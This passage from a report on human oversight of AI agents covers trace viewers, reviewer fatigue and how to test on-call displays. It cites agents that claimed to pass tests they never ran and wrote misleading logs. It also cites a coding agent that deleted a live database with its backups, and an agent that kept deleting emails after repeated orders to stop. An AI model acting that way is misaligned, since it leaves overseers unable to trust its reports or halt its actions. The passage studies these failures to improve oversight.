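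The log can be wrong too. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bugs in coding agents, describes an agent whose edits never reached the code even though the editing tool returned a success message. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent ordered a pizza with extras. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping basket and the browser showed two, but the study participant believed the log. The engineer at the tank plant should therefore compare the agent's message with the log, and the log with the files.

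Jarmak turns this into the rule that an agent's claim to have finished can mark its work as ready for checking, but only evidence from outside the agent can mark it as complete. In one set of trials she describes, a model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them. For the new alarm, separate software would run the tests after the agent stopped, and the display would show that result instead of the agent's claim. The display should also show which version of the software the result applies to, because the agent might have changed the code after its last successful test.

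### How developers check agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. They found four kinds of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting up the agent and its limits before giving it a task.
- *Co-planning* means working out the plan with the agent before it starts.
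- *Real-time monitoring* means watching it work.
- *Post hoc review* means examining the result afterwards.

An analyst called to a plant that somebody else set up has no equivalent of the first two. They matter to a reviewer because they record what she wanted. If the engineer told the agent in advance not to touch the existing alarms, software can compare every changed file with that instruction.

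The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some also assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Both shortcuts seem risky. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps and sometimes claimed to have passed tests they had not run.

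Twelve of the 17, like the interviewers, worked at Microsoft, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Interviews can show which shortcuts experienced people use, but not how often the shortcuts fail. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed another 12 regular users of coding agents, most of whom reviewed a run only after it had finished. They distrusted summaries written by the agent and wanted to see its actions. They also complained that logs showed errors without their causes.

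### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. They start from Bainbridge's observation that automation erodes the skills an operator needs to take over, and add a way in which the problem could feed on itself:

1. An agent repeatedly asks for permission, and the user gradually stops reading the requests before approving them. They call this *approval fatigue*.
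2. The user does less of the work personally, so they become worse at judging it.
3. Developers count the user's approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the next version.
4. That version learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users approve its work with even less scrutiny.

The first two steps have some support. Developers have described losing concentration while supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other AI tools in which people lost skill or relied on the tool too much. The last two steps are a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a potential feedback loop. Their position paper has no experiment of its own and does not establish how quickly people get worse at overseeing agents, or whether practice could offset the loss.

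Much of Mitchell and colleagues' argument concerns people who approve steps while an agent is running, and only part of it applies to someone who reviews the run afterwards. The middle column of the table below follows their argument, and most of the last column is inferred from it.

| | Approving steps during the run | Reviewing the run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Fatigue** | Comes from repeated requests | Comes from the length of the record |
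| **Skill** | Declines if the agent does most of the work | Declines for the same reason |
| **First impression** | The agent's proposed action | The agent's finished work and its self-report |
| **What the person can prevent** | The next action | Use of the result, but not harm already done |

Some of their remedies suit a person who approves an agent's steps. An organisation can define what the agent may do without asking, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgement. At an important step, the software can offer several options instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. Breaks and shorter shifts also help, because nobody can scrutinise requests all day.

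Other remedies suit a reviewer. The agent can finish a sensible unit of work and then present all its changes as a *diff*, a comparison of the files before and after. The reviewer can write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's, which serves the same purpose as showing a tank analyst the evidence before the diagnosis. An organisation can also plant known errors in some of the work to test whether reviewers catch them, and regularly compare agents' summaries with the raw logs.

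A few remedies apply to both. People should sometimes do the underlying work without an agent, and nobody who benefits from a result should approve it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that reviewing outputs afterwards is enough, because it misses too many errors, and they want people to assess agents in real time as well. But an organisation that had somebody watch every run would lose most of the benefit of leaving agents to work alone. Mitchell and colleagues also anticipate the objection that better displays will solve the problem. They partly agree, but reply that no display can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or does not know the subject. This applies to on-call work too.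 A good display would help the engineer find the new alarm's limit, but she still has to know whether that limit suits the pump.

### Incidents with little or no time to intervene

Some failures happen too quickly for any display to help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents by how the interaction between people and an AI agent failed. It uses "agent" broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants as well as software that works alone for hours.

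The researchers took the incidents from two public databases, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for 98 named products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which gave 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction with people. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not picked up and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 in all.

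They counted an incident as high-autonomy if the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. In low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. One incident can appear in several rows of this table:

| Type of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects** | 152 | 114 | 38 |
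| **Late or no chance to intervene** | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| **An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed** | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| **No effective repair afterwards** | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| **People could not see what the agent was doing** | 38 | 19 | 19 |

A late or absent chance to intervene contributed to 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22 per cent) and 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (about 1 per cent). Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of such differences, because the databases contain only publicly reported failures. News outlets report when an agent destroys a company's data in seconds, but usually not when a user stops one in time. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents leave people no time to intervene.

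In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Google allows its on-call engineers five minutes to respond to a page, so nobody could have been called in time to prevent this. Narrower permissions and a backup that the agent cannot reach have to be in place before the run. Jarmak likewise recommends keeping the means of recovery where the same failure cannot destroy it, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions does not remove its ability to do damage.

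A better control could have helped in a slower incident, in which an agent was deleting messages from the email inbox of a director at Meta. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, and by the time she got to her computer it had deleted more than 200 messages. An on-call display for agents should include a stop button that works from wherever the analyst receives the alert and halts the program directly instead of sending the agent another instruction.

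### Tools for reading an agent's run

Researchers have built several tools that make an agent's record, often called a *trace*, easier to read. Yan and colleagues' VibeTrace divides a job into cards, one for each subtask. Each card shows the agent's actions as a chain of symbols, which are red for failed actions and larger for actions that took longer. The card also gives the total time, the cost and the amount of text the model processed.

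The user can filter the actions by duration or amount of text, and select one to open its original record. These filters are better for finding wasted effort than for finding damage. The nine-second deletion would have appeared as a small symbol, and a filter for slow actions would have hidden it. A filter for actions that cannot be undone would be more useful to the engineer.

The other tools divide the record differently. AgentStepper summarizes each event in one sentence and shows every code change as a diff. TraceView is designed for agents that repair bugs (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, *TraceView*, 2026). It separates the agent's thoughts from its actions and their results. Users can label how these relate and see the run as a graph, which should make it easier to spot when an agent is repeating itself. Five researchers tried TraceView and answered a survey, too few to show whether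 it improves diagnosis.

Yan and colleagues compared VibeTrace with the ordinary logs of the coding agent it runs on. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They answered 95 per cent correctly with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44.0 seconds, and 76 per cent correctly with the logs, taking 99.7 seconds. This is strong evidence that a structured display helps people find answers in a record. But the participants were given their questions, while an engineer reviewing a real run also has to think of them. Similarly, people who used a change-history display did best when its rules already covered the important changes.

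The experiment in *AgentStepper* required more independent diagnosis, because participants had to find bugs in the agents' own software. Six of the 10 people with the tool identified the bugs, compared with two of the 12 without it. In both groups, people who knew language-model agents well generally did better. With so few participants, chance or the makeup of the groups could explain part of the difference. The diffs probably explain part of it too, since they let people see that an edit had not reached the code.

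### Finding errors in finished runs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the studies closest to the engineer's situation. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. Several people said they would like to leave the agent running and come back later, but found the record repetitive and hard to return to.

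In the second study, people judged whether the answer from a finished run was correct, with the help of three kinds of summary:

- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A *cited summary* described the answer and the process in prose, with links to screenshots.
- A *specification* listed what a correct answer required, and the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one assumption was that the family did not live in the state of Washington, whose residents pay less.

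| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | 39% | 427 seconds |
| **Cited summary** | 52% | 294 seconds |
| **Specification** | 65% | 542 seconds |

Participants used each summary on different tasks, which may account for some of the differences. The times also include thinking aloud and writing answers. The participants' reasons help explain the flowchart's poor result. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a misread price, and a flowchart shows the sequence without the price. The specification had the opposite weakness, since some participants could not tell how its items fitted into the run and went back to the full record.

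For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Selecting a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot in the record. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, with about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

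Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that people detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers with the new one. When people detected an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, but with so few cases the true difference could be zero.

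The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The green ticks may have contributed, because a requirement received one even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The researchers had written the requirements and annotations by hand, but followed the agent's account. People could follow a link from the tick to the evidence, but many checked only the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

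The engineer's display should therefore distinguish what the agent claims from what other software has confirmed. In the table below, only the first item would be marked as confirmed.

| Item | Source | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| **The alarm sounds when the pump runs ten points too fast** | Separate test after the run | Confirmed, with a link to the test |
| **All tests pass** | The agent's message | Claimed, but the log contains no test |
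| **The old alarms are unchanged** | Comparison of the files | Contradicted, as one limit has changed |
| **Normal pump speed comes from last month's data** | The agent's assumption | For the engineer to judge |

Participants in the second study liked the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. Both are hard to get from a log, which records what the agent did but not the alternatives it passed over. The assumption about last month's data might be the most important item in the table, because if the pump was already wearing out then, the new alarm would treat a worn pump as normal.

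Even experts with a complete record do not always agree. Gomez and colleagues asked a specialist to grade 561 statements from HERA's sessions as correct, partly correct or wrong. A second specialist graded 145 of them and agreed with the first on 65 per cent of those. In one session, the agent reached the same conclusion as the specialist, but two of its four lines of evidence were wrong. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have trusted the agent too much.

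### Correcting a run and learning from it

Once the engineer has found the changed alarm limit, she has to correct it. In most coding agents she can either add an instruction at the end of the conversation, which risks building on the mistake, or start again, which risks throwing away good work. VibeTrace lets the user go back to an earlier action and continue from there on a new branch, while the old branch stays visible for comparison. Going back would not undo what the agent did outside its own files, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

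VibeTrace can also turn a correction into a written instruction for later jobs, much as Apprentice's designers hoped to do for satellites. Yan and colleagues tested this on 20 programming tasks, running each five times. The share of tasks solved rose from 65 to 68 per cent, less than one extra task in 20, while the cost fell by about 16 per cent. The feedback came from an automatic checker with standard messages, so the test does not show how well the method works with people's corrections. The language model that did the programming also selected, in separate sessions, which corrections to keep. In Gomez and colleagues' laboratory, a second agent reads the archive after each session and proposes changes to the instructions, but a person accepts or rejects each one, and the team can restore any earlier version. This is a sensible precaution for the tank plant, where a badly worded lesson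 from one night could affect every later change to the alarms.

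## Testing whether a display makes assessment faster and more accurate

Suppose a team has built a new display for the tank and wants to know whether it will help on-call analysts understand faults sooner and act better. The quickest ways to test it are to ask people how they like it or to measure how well they monitor a simulated plant with it. Both can reveal flaws, but a display that does well in both could still leave the analyst who logs in at 03:52 unable to tell what has happened.

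### What ratings, monitoring and quizzes leave untested

Yan and colleagues asked eight expert users to rate VibeTrace on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored out of 100. The average was 85.9, so they evidently found the tool easy to use, but the score doesn't show whether they would have spotted bad work with it.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 systematic reviews, and most of the studies in those reviews found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their awareness and tests of what they knew. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people who happen to succeed may rate their awareness higher afterwards. An analyst who doesn't know that a pump tripped also can't account for that gap when rating his awareness.

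In monitoring experiments, the weakness is instead that participants remember the run. Even in studies of recovery from interruptions, participants had seen the situation minutes earlier.

People quizzed about finished runs don't have that memory, but the quizzes usually test whether they can look things up. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about the runs of AI agents, and the quiz told them where to find the relevant information. They averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93 per cent right with the new interface, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with an existing one.

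People can also know the steps of a run and still misjudge whether it succeeded. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 people reviewed agents' work with or without a diagram of the steps. With the diagram, they recalled 94 per cent of the main steps but correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions. Without it, they recalled 78 per cent and judged correctly in 7 of 23. The diagram helped, but a test of recall alone would have made the participants' understanding with it look almost complete. They had watched a reproduction of each run before judging it, so the results may not hold for someone who saw none of the run.

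### A test built around the call

A suitable test reproduces the analyst's position as closely as possible. For the tank, it could work like this:

1. People outside the design team choose the runs. In half of them a fault requires intervention, and in the other half the automation is coping and the analyst should leave it alone.
2. Experts agree in advance on the cause, the likely course of events and the acceptable actions for each run.
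3. The team recruits people qualified to take such calls, none of whom has seen the runs.
4. Each participant receives the alert while doing something else, in the wording that the real system would use.
5. Twelve minutes pass before the participant can open the display, the same delay that the analyst at home would face.
6. The participant opens either the old display or the new one, and the clock starts.
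7. When the participant is ready to act, or when time runs out, the experimenter asks what happened, why, what will happen next and what to do.

A simulator is better than a recording for the last question because it can show the effects of the chosen action. If the participant reduces demand, the level should fall more slowly. With a recording, he can only describe what he would do, and the data on the screen will soon differ from what his action would have produced. Recordings of real faults are still valuable because they contain noise and coincidences that a simulator's designers may not have thought of. A team could use them for the questions about history and cause.

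Participants should answer in their own words before they see any prepared choices. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but an option such as "a leak in the tank" may suggest a cause the participant had not considered. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten people eight videos of driving scenes and, when each video stopped, had them describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Controllers in the AutoPass evaluation answered similar open questions, although they had watched the replay up to each event.

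Analysts must also be able to answer "I can't tell yet". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered "insufficient information" as an answer in one of their studies and found that it was a valid response for several tasks. At 03:52, the tank's readings fit a leak, a worn pump or a faulty meter. An analyst who names all three and says how to tell them apart deserves more credit than one who guesses "leak".

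### What to measure

| Measure | How to score it in the tank run |
|---|---|
| **Time to a correct assessment** | Minutes from opening the display to an explanation that the experts accept |
| **Cause** | Whether he includes the leak and can say which readings support it |
| **Forecast** | Whether his estimate of when the level will reach 30 per cent is within, say, five minutes |
| **Quality of action** | The lowest level reached, the liquid lost and the production lost in the simulator |
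| **Confidence** | His rating from 1 to 7, given before he learns the answer |

The team should report how many participants had a correct assessment after 10, 20 and 28 minutes, rather than average the times of only those who succeeded. The 28-minute figure shows how many were in time to save the tank. Suppose five out of ten people find the cause with one display, in an average of 8 minutes, and all ten find it with another, in an average of 12. The first display looks faster only because the people who would have taken longest never finished.

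Evaluators need to score action separately from diagnosis because an analyst can choose the right action for the wrong reason. At the tank, reducing demand helps whatever the cause, so an analyst who misdiagnoses the fault may still gain time. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. A team that measured only the outcome could wrongly conclude that its display had helped analysts understand the fault.

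An analyst's confidence is useful if it is lower when he is wrong, because this prompts him to check or ask for help. The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested seems to have removed this difference. With the ordinary display, people were 1.4 points less confident in the answers they wrongly accepted than in those they rightly accepted. With the new one, they were about equally confident in both, although people wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each display.

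### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

The best-known test of awareness is Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, hides the displays and asks questions about perception, comprehension and projection of the situation. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. For the tank, the questions might be "What is the level?", "Can the controller hold it?" and "When will it reach 30 per cent?"

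*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a typical flight simulator session. The researchers froze the simulation six times, for no more than five minutes each, while participants turned away from the instruments and answered a total of 38 written questions. But the researchers scheduled the freezes in advance, after each part of the flight, and combined all the answers into a single score. Two pilots can get the same total even if one misread an instrument and the other read it correctly but did not understand what it meant.

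Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current method. It detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The main alternative, the *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM), did so in 64 per cent. In SPAM, participants answer one question at a time while the task continues and the displays remain visible, and researchers record how long each answer takes. These percentages count as detection rates only if the expected differences were real. Endsley, who invented SAGAT, is a major source of the evidence for it. Her paper *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) also compares the two methods.

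The method has several problems when applied to on-call work. Hiding the display tests what the analyst remembers, but he doesn't need to memorise the pump speed if he can find it in two seconds. A five-minute freeze also gives him time to think while the tank stops emptying, which spoils any measurement of how quickly he assesses the situation. The questions can also give away the answer. If he is asked "When did the pump begin to speed up?", he learns that it did, and he may go straight to that graph when the simulation resumes.

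Standard questions also cover only the present and the near future, so the experimenter must add questions about the past, such as which changes came before the alarm. A 28-minute assessment allows only one or two freezes, and Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT is less sensitive when researchers use so few. Researchers cannot freeze a real plant, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* raises the same difficulty for tests on public roads.

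The team could therefore freeze some runs to check what analysts have understood after, say, five minutes, and use other runs to measure their speed. SPAM seems closer to on-call work because it keeps the displays visible and times the answers, but its questions can also hint at the answer, and they interrupt people who are already busy. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM worsened performance or workload, while none of 11 found this for SAGAT.

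### Runs that the analyst should leave alone

Every run in *From Review to Reuse* contained an error, so a participant who judged every run faulty without looking would have scored 100 per cent. A test with only faulty runs can't show whether a display helps people recognise faults or just makes them suspicious.

The sound runs must produce alerts too, or participants will know the answer from the alert alone, before they log in. For instance, the pump could reach its maximum speed because the plant is drawing extra liquid for a scheduled batch. The level falls to 60 per cent and recovers when the batch ends. An analyst who shuts the plant down loses a day's production unnecessarily.

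Here is an invented comparison of two displays, each tested on 20 faulty runs and 20 sound ones:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct interventions in 20 faulty runs** | 16 | 18 |
| **Needless interventions in 20 sound runs** | 4 | 9 |
| **Hit rate** | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **False-alarm rate** | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Display B catches more faults, but its users also intervene more often when nothing is wrong. The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", separates the ability to tell the two kinds of run apart from a general readiness to intervene:

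d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, 80 per cent of the curve lies below 0.84, so z(0.80) = 0.84. The results are:

- Display A: 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68
- Display B: 1.28 − (−0.13) = 1.41

The formula assumes that each run gives the analyst some impression of trouble, which is stronger on average when there is a fault. Impressions vary from run to run, and the formula assumes that those from faulty runs and those from sound runs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The analyst intervenes when the impression passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but does not change d′, the distance between the centres of the curves.

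Users therefore discriminate better with display A. If they lowered their threshold for intervening until they also made 9 needless interventions, the model predicts they would catch about 19 of the 20 faults, one more than with display B. The team could try to lower the threshold through training, whereas training display B's users to intervene less readily would make them miss more faults.

The choice between displays also depends on the relative harm of misses and needless interventions, which d′ does not measure. As the two displays stand, B catches two more faults but leads to five more needless interventions. If faulty and sound runs are equally common, B is the better choice when missing a fault is more than two and a half times as harmful as intervening needlessly.

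Forty runs per display would also be too few to show that A is better. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent range for the difference of 0.28 is roughly −1.0 to 1.6. The team would need more than 400 runs of each kind on each display to distinguish a difference this small from chance.

A few answers can change d′ considerably, as the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows. People did equally well with both displays on wrong answers, but they needlessly rejected two of the 24 correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. Because z of zero is infinite, statisticians often add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With that correction, those two answers raise d′ from 1.38 with the ordinary display to 2.15 with the new one. The team should therefore always publish the counts alongside d′.

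### Separating the display from the watching

A result from people who monitor the automation may not hold for on-call analysts. The team can test this with a two-by-two experiment in which participants either watch the run or do not, and then assess it with either the ordinary display or the new one. All participants should start the assessment at the same point in the run. If the watchers started at the alarm and the others 12 minutes later, the delay could explain any difference between the two groups.

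The table shows some possible results, using invented numbers. Each cell gives the number of correct assessments out of 20, first with the ordinary display and then with the new one.

| People who watched | People who did not | What the result would imply |
|---|---|---|
| **14, then 17** | 8, then 11 | The new display helps everyone equally, but does not make up for missing the run |
| **16, then 16** | 8, then 14 | It supplies history that the watchers already had |
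| **12, then 17** | 8, then 8 | It depends on what people remember, so it suits the control room and not the analyst |
| **12, then 16** | 12, then 16 | Watching gave no advantage with these faults, so findings from monitoring may carry over to similar ones |

To see whether the display's benefit depends on watching the automation, the team subtracts the watchers' gain from the non-watchers' gain. In the second row, the difference is (14 − 8) − (16 − 16) = 6. A conventional monitoring experiment, which includes only watchers, would have shown no benefit and led the team to reject a display that closes most of the gap between the two groups. In the third row, the difference is −5, and the same experiment would have led the team to approve a display that does nothing for non-watchers.

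People who had not watched the automation might even do better, because of the newcomer's advantage seen in the shuttle handovers. If so, that would be a reason to call in a second person for difficult faults, even at a plant with an operator.

The runs must be neither too easy nor too hard. If watchers already score 19 out of 20 with the ordinary display, the new one can barely improve their score, and the result will look like the second row however good the new display is. The experiment also takes a lot of time, because somebody has to sit through each run and comparing two gains requires more data than measuring one.

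### Few experts, practice and rare faults

A plant may have only eight people who are qualified to take its calls. Each of them can assess many runs, but the team learns less from 40 assessments by one person than from 40 by different people, because that person's habits affect all 40. The analysis has to allow for assessments that come from the same person.

Zhao and colleagues compared two interfaces by subtracting each participant's average time with one from their average time with the other. If the interfaces were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. With eight participants, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs. The published p-value of 0.023 means that six of these combinations produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

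With five people, there are only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A study of five could therefore not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with this method, however good the display, though it might still reveal serious faults in the design. Students can enlarge the sample for simple questions, such as whether people can read the timeline, but their results can't show whether an engineer who knows the pump would diagnose it correctly.

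Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of the display. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people answered questions about agents' runs with a command-line viewer and then with a new graphical one. They got 21 of 25 answers right with the new viewer, but they had all already practised with the old one. Half the participants should start with each display. Each person also needs different runs for the two displays, as Zhao and colleagues arranged, because people would remember a run they had already assessed.

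Too much practice also makes the test unrealistic. An on-call analyst may open the display only a few times a year, so testing people minutes after training will overstate how well a hard-to-remember design works. The team could train people, wait two months and then test them without a reminder.

The rarity of faults is the hardest condition to reproduce. Half the runs in the test are faulty, whereas very few of the TRACE satellite's alerts required an engineer in the control room. Suppose that 10 of every 100 calls to the tank need an intervention. At the rates in the invented comparison, display A would lead to 8 correct interventions and 18 needless ones, and display B to 9 correct and about 40 needless. B's one extra correct intervention would then come with about 22 more needless ones, compared with two and a half in the test. This calculation assumes that analysts keep the same threshold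 for intervening when faults are rare, but they may become slower to believe an alert after many false ones.

The plant could test a display with unannounced drills, occasionally paging an analyst to a simulated run that is marked as a drill and has no connection to the real equipment. One drill a month for each of eight analysts would give 96 assessments a year, spread over nights and weekends, though the analysts would lose some sleep. The plant could also record each analyst's first explanation and confidence during real calls, then compare them with the cause engineers eventually find. These calls would be too few to compare two displays, but they would include faults nobody had thought to put in the test.
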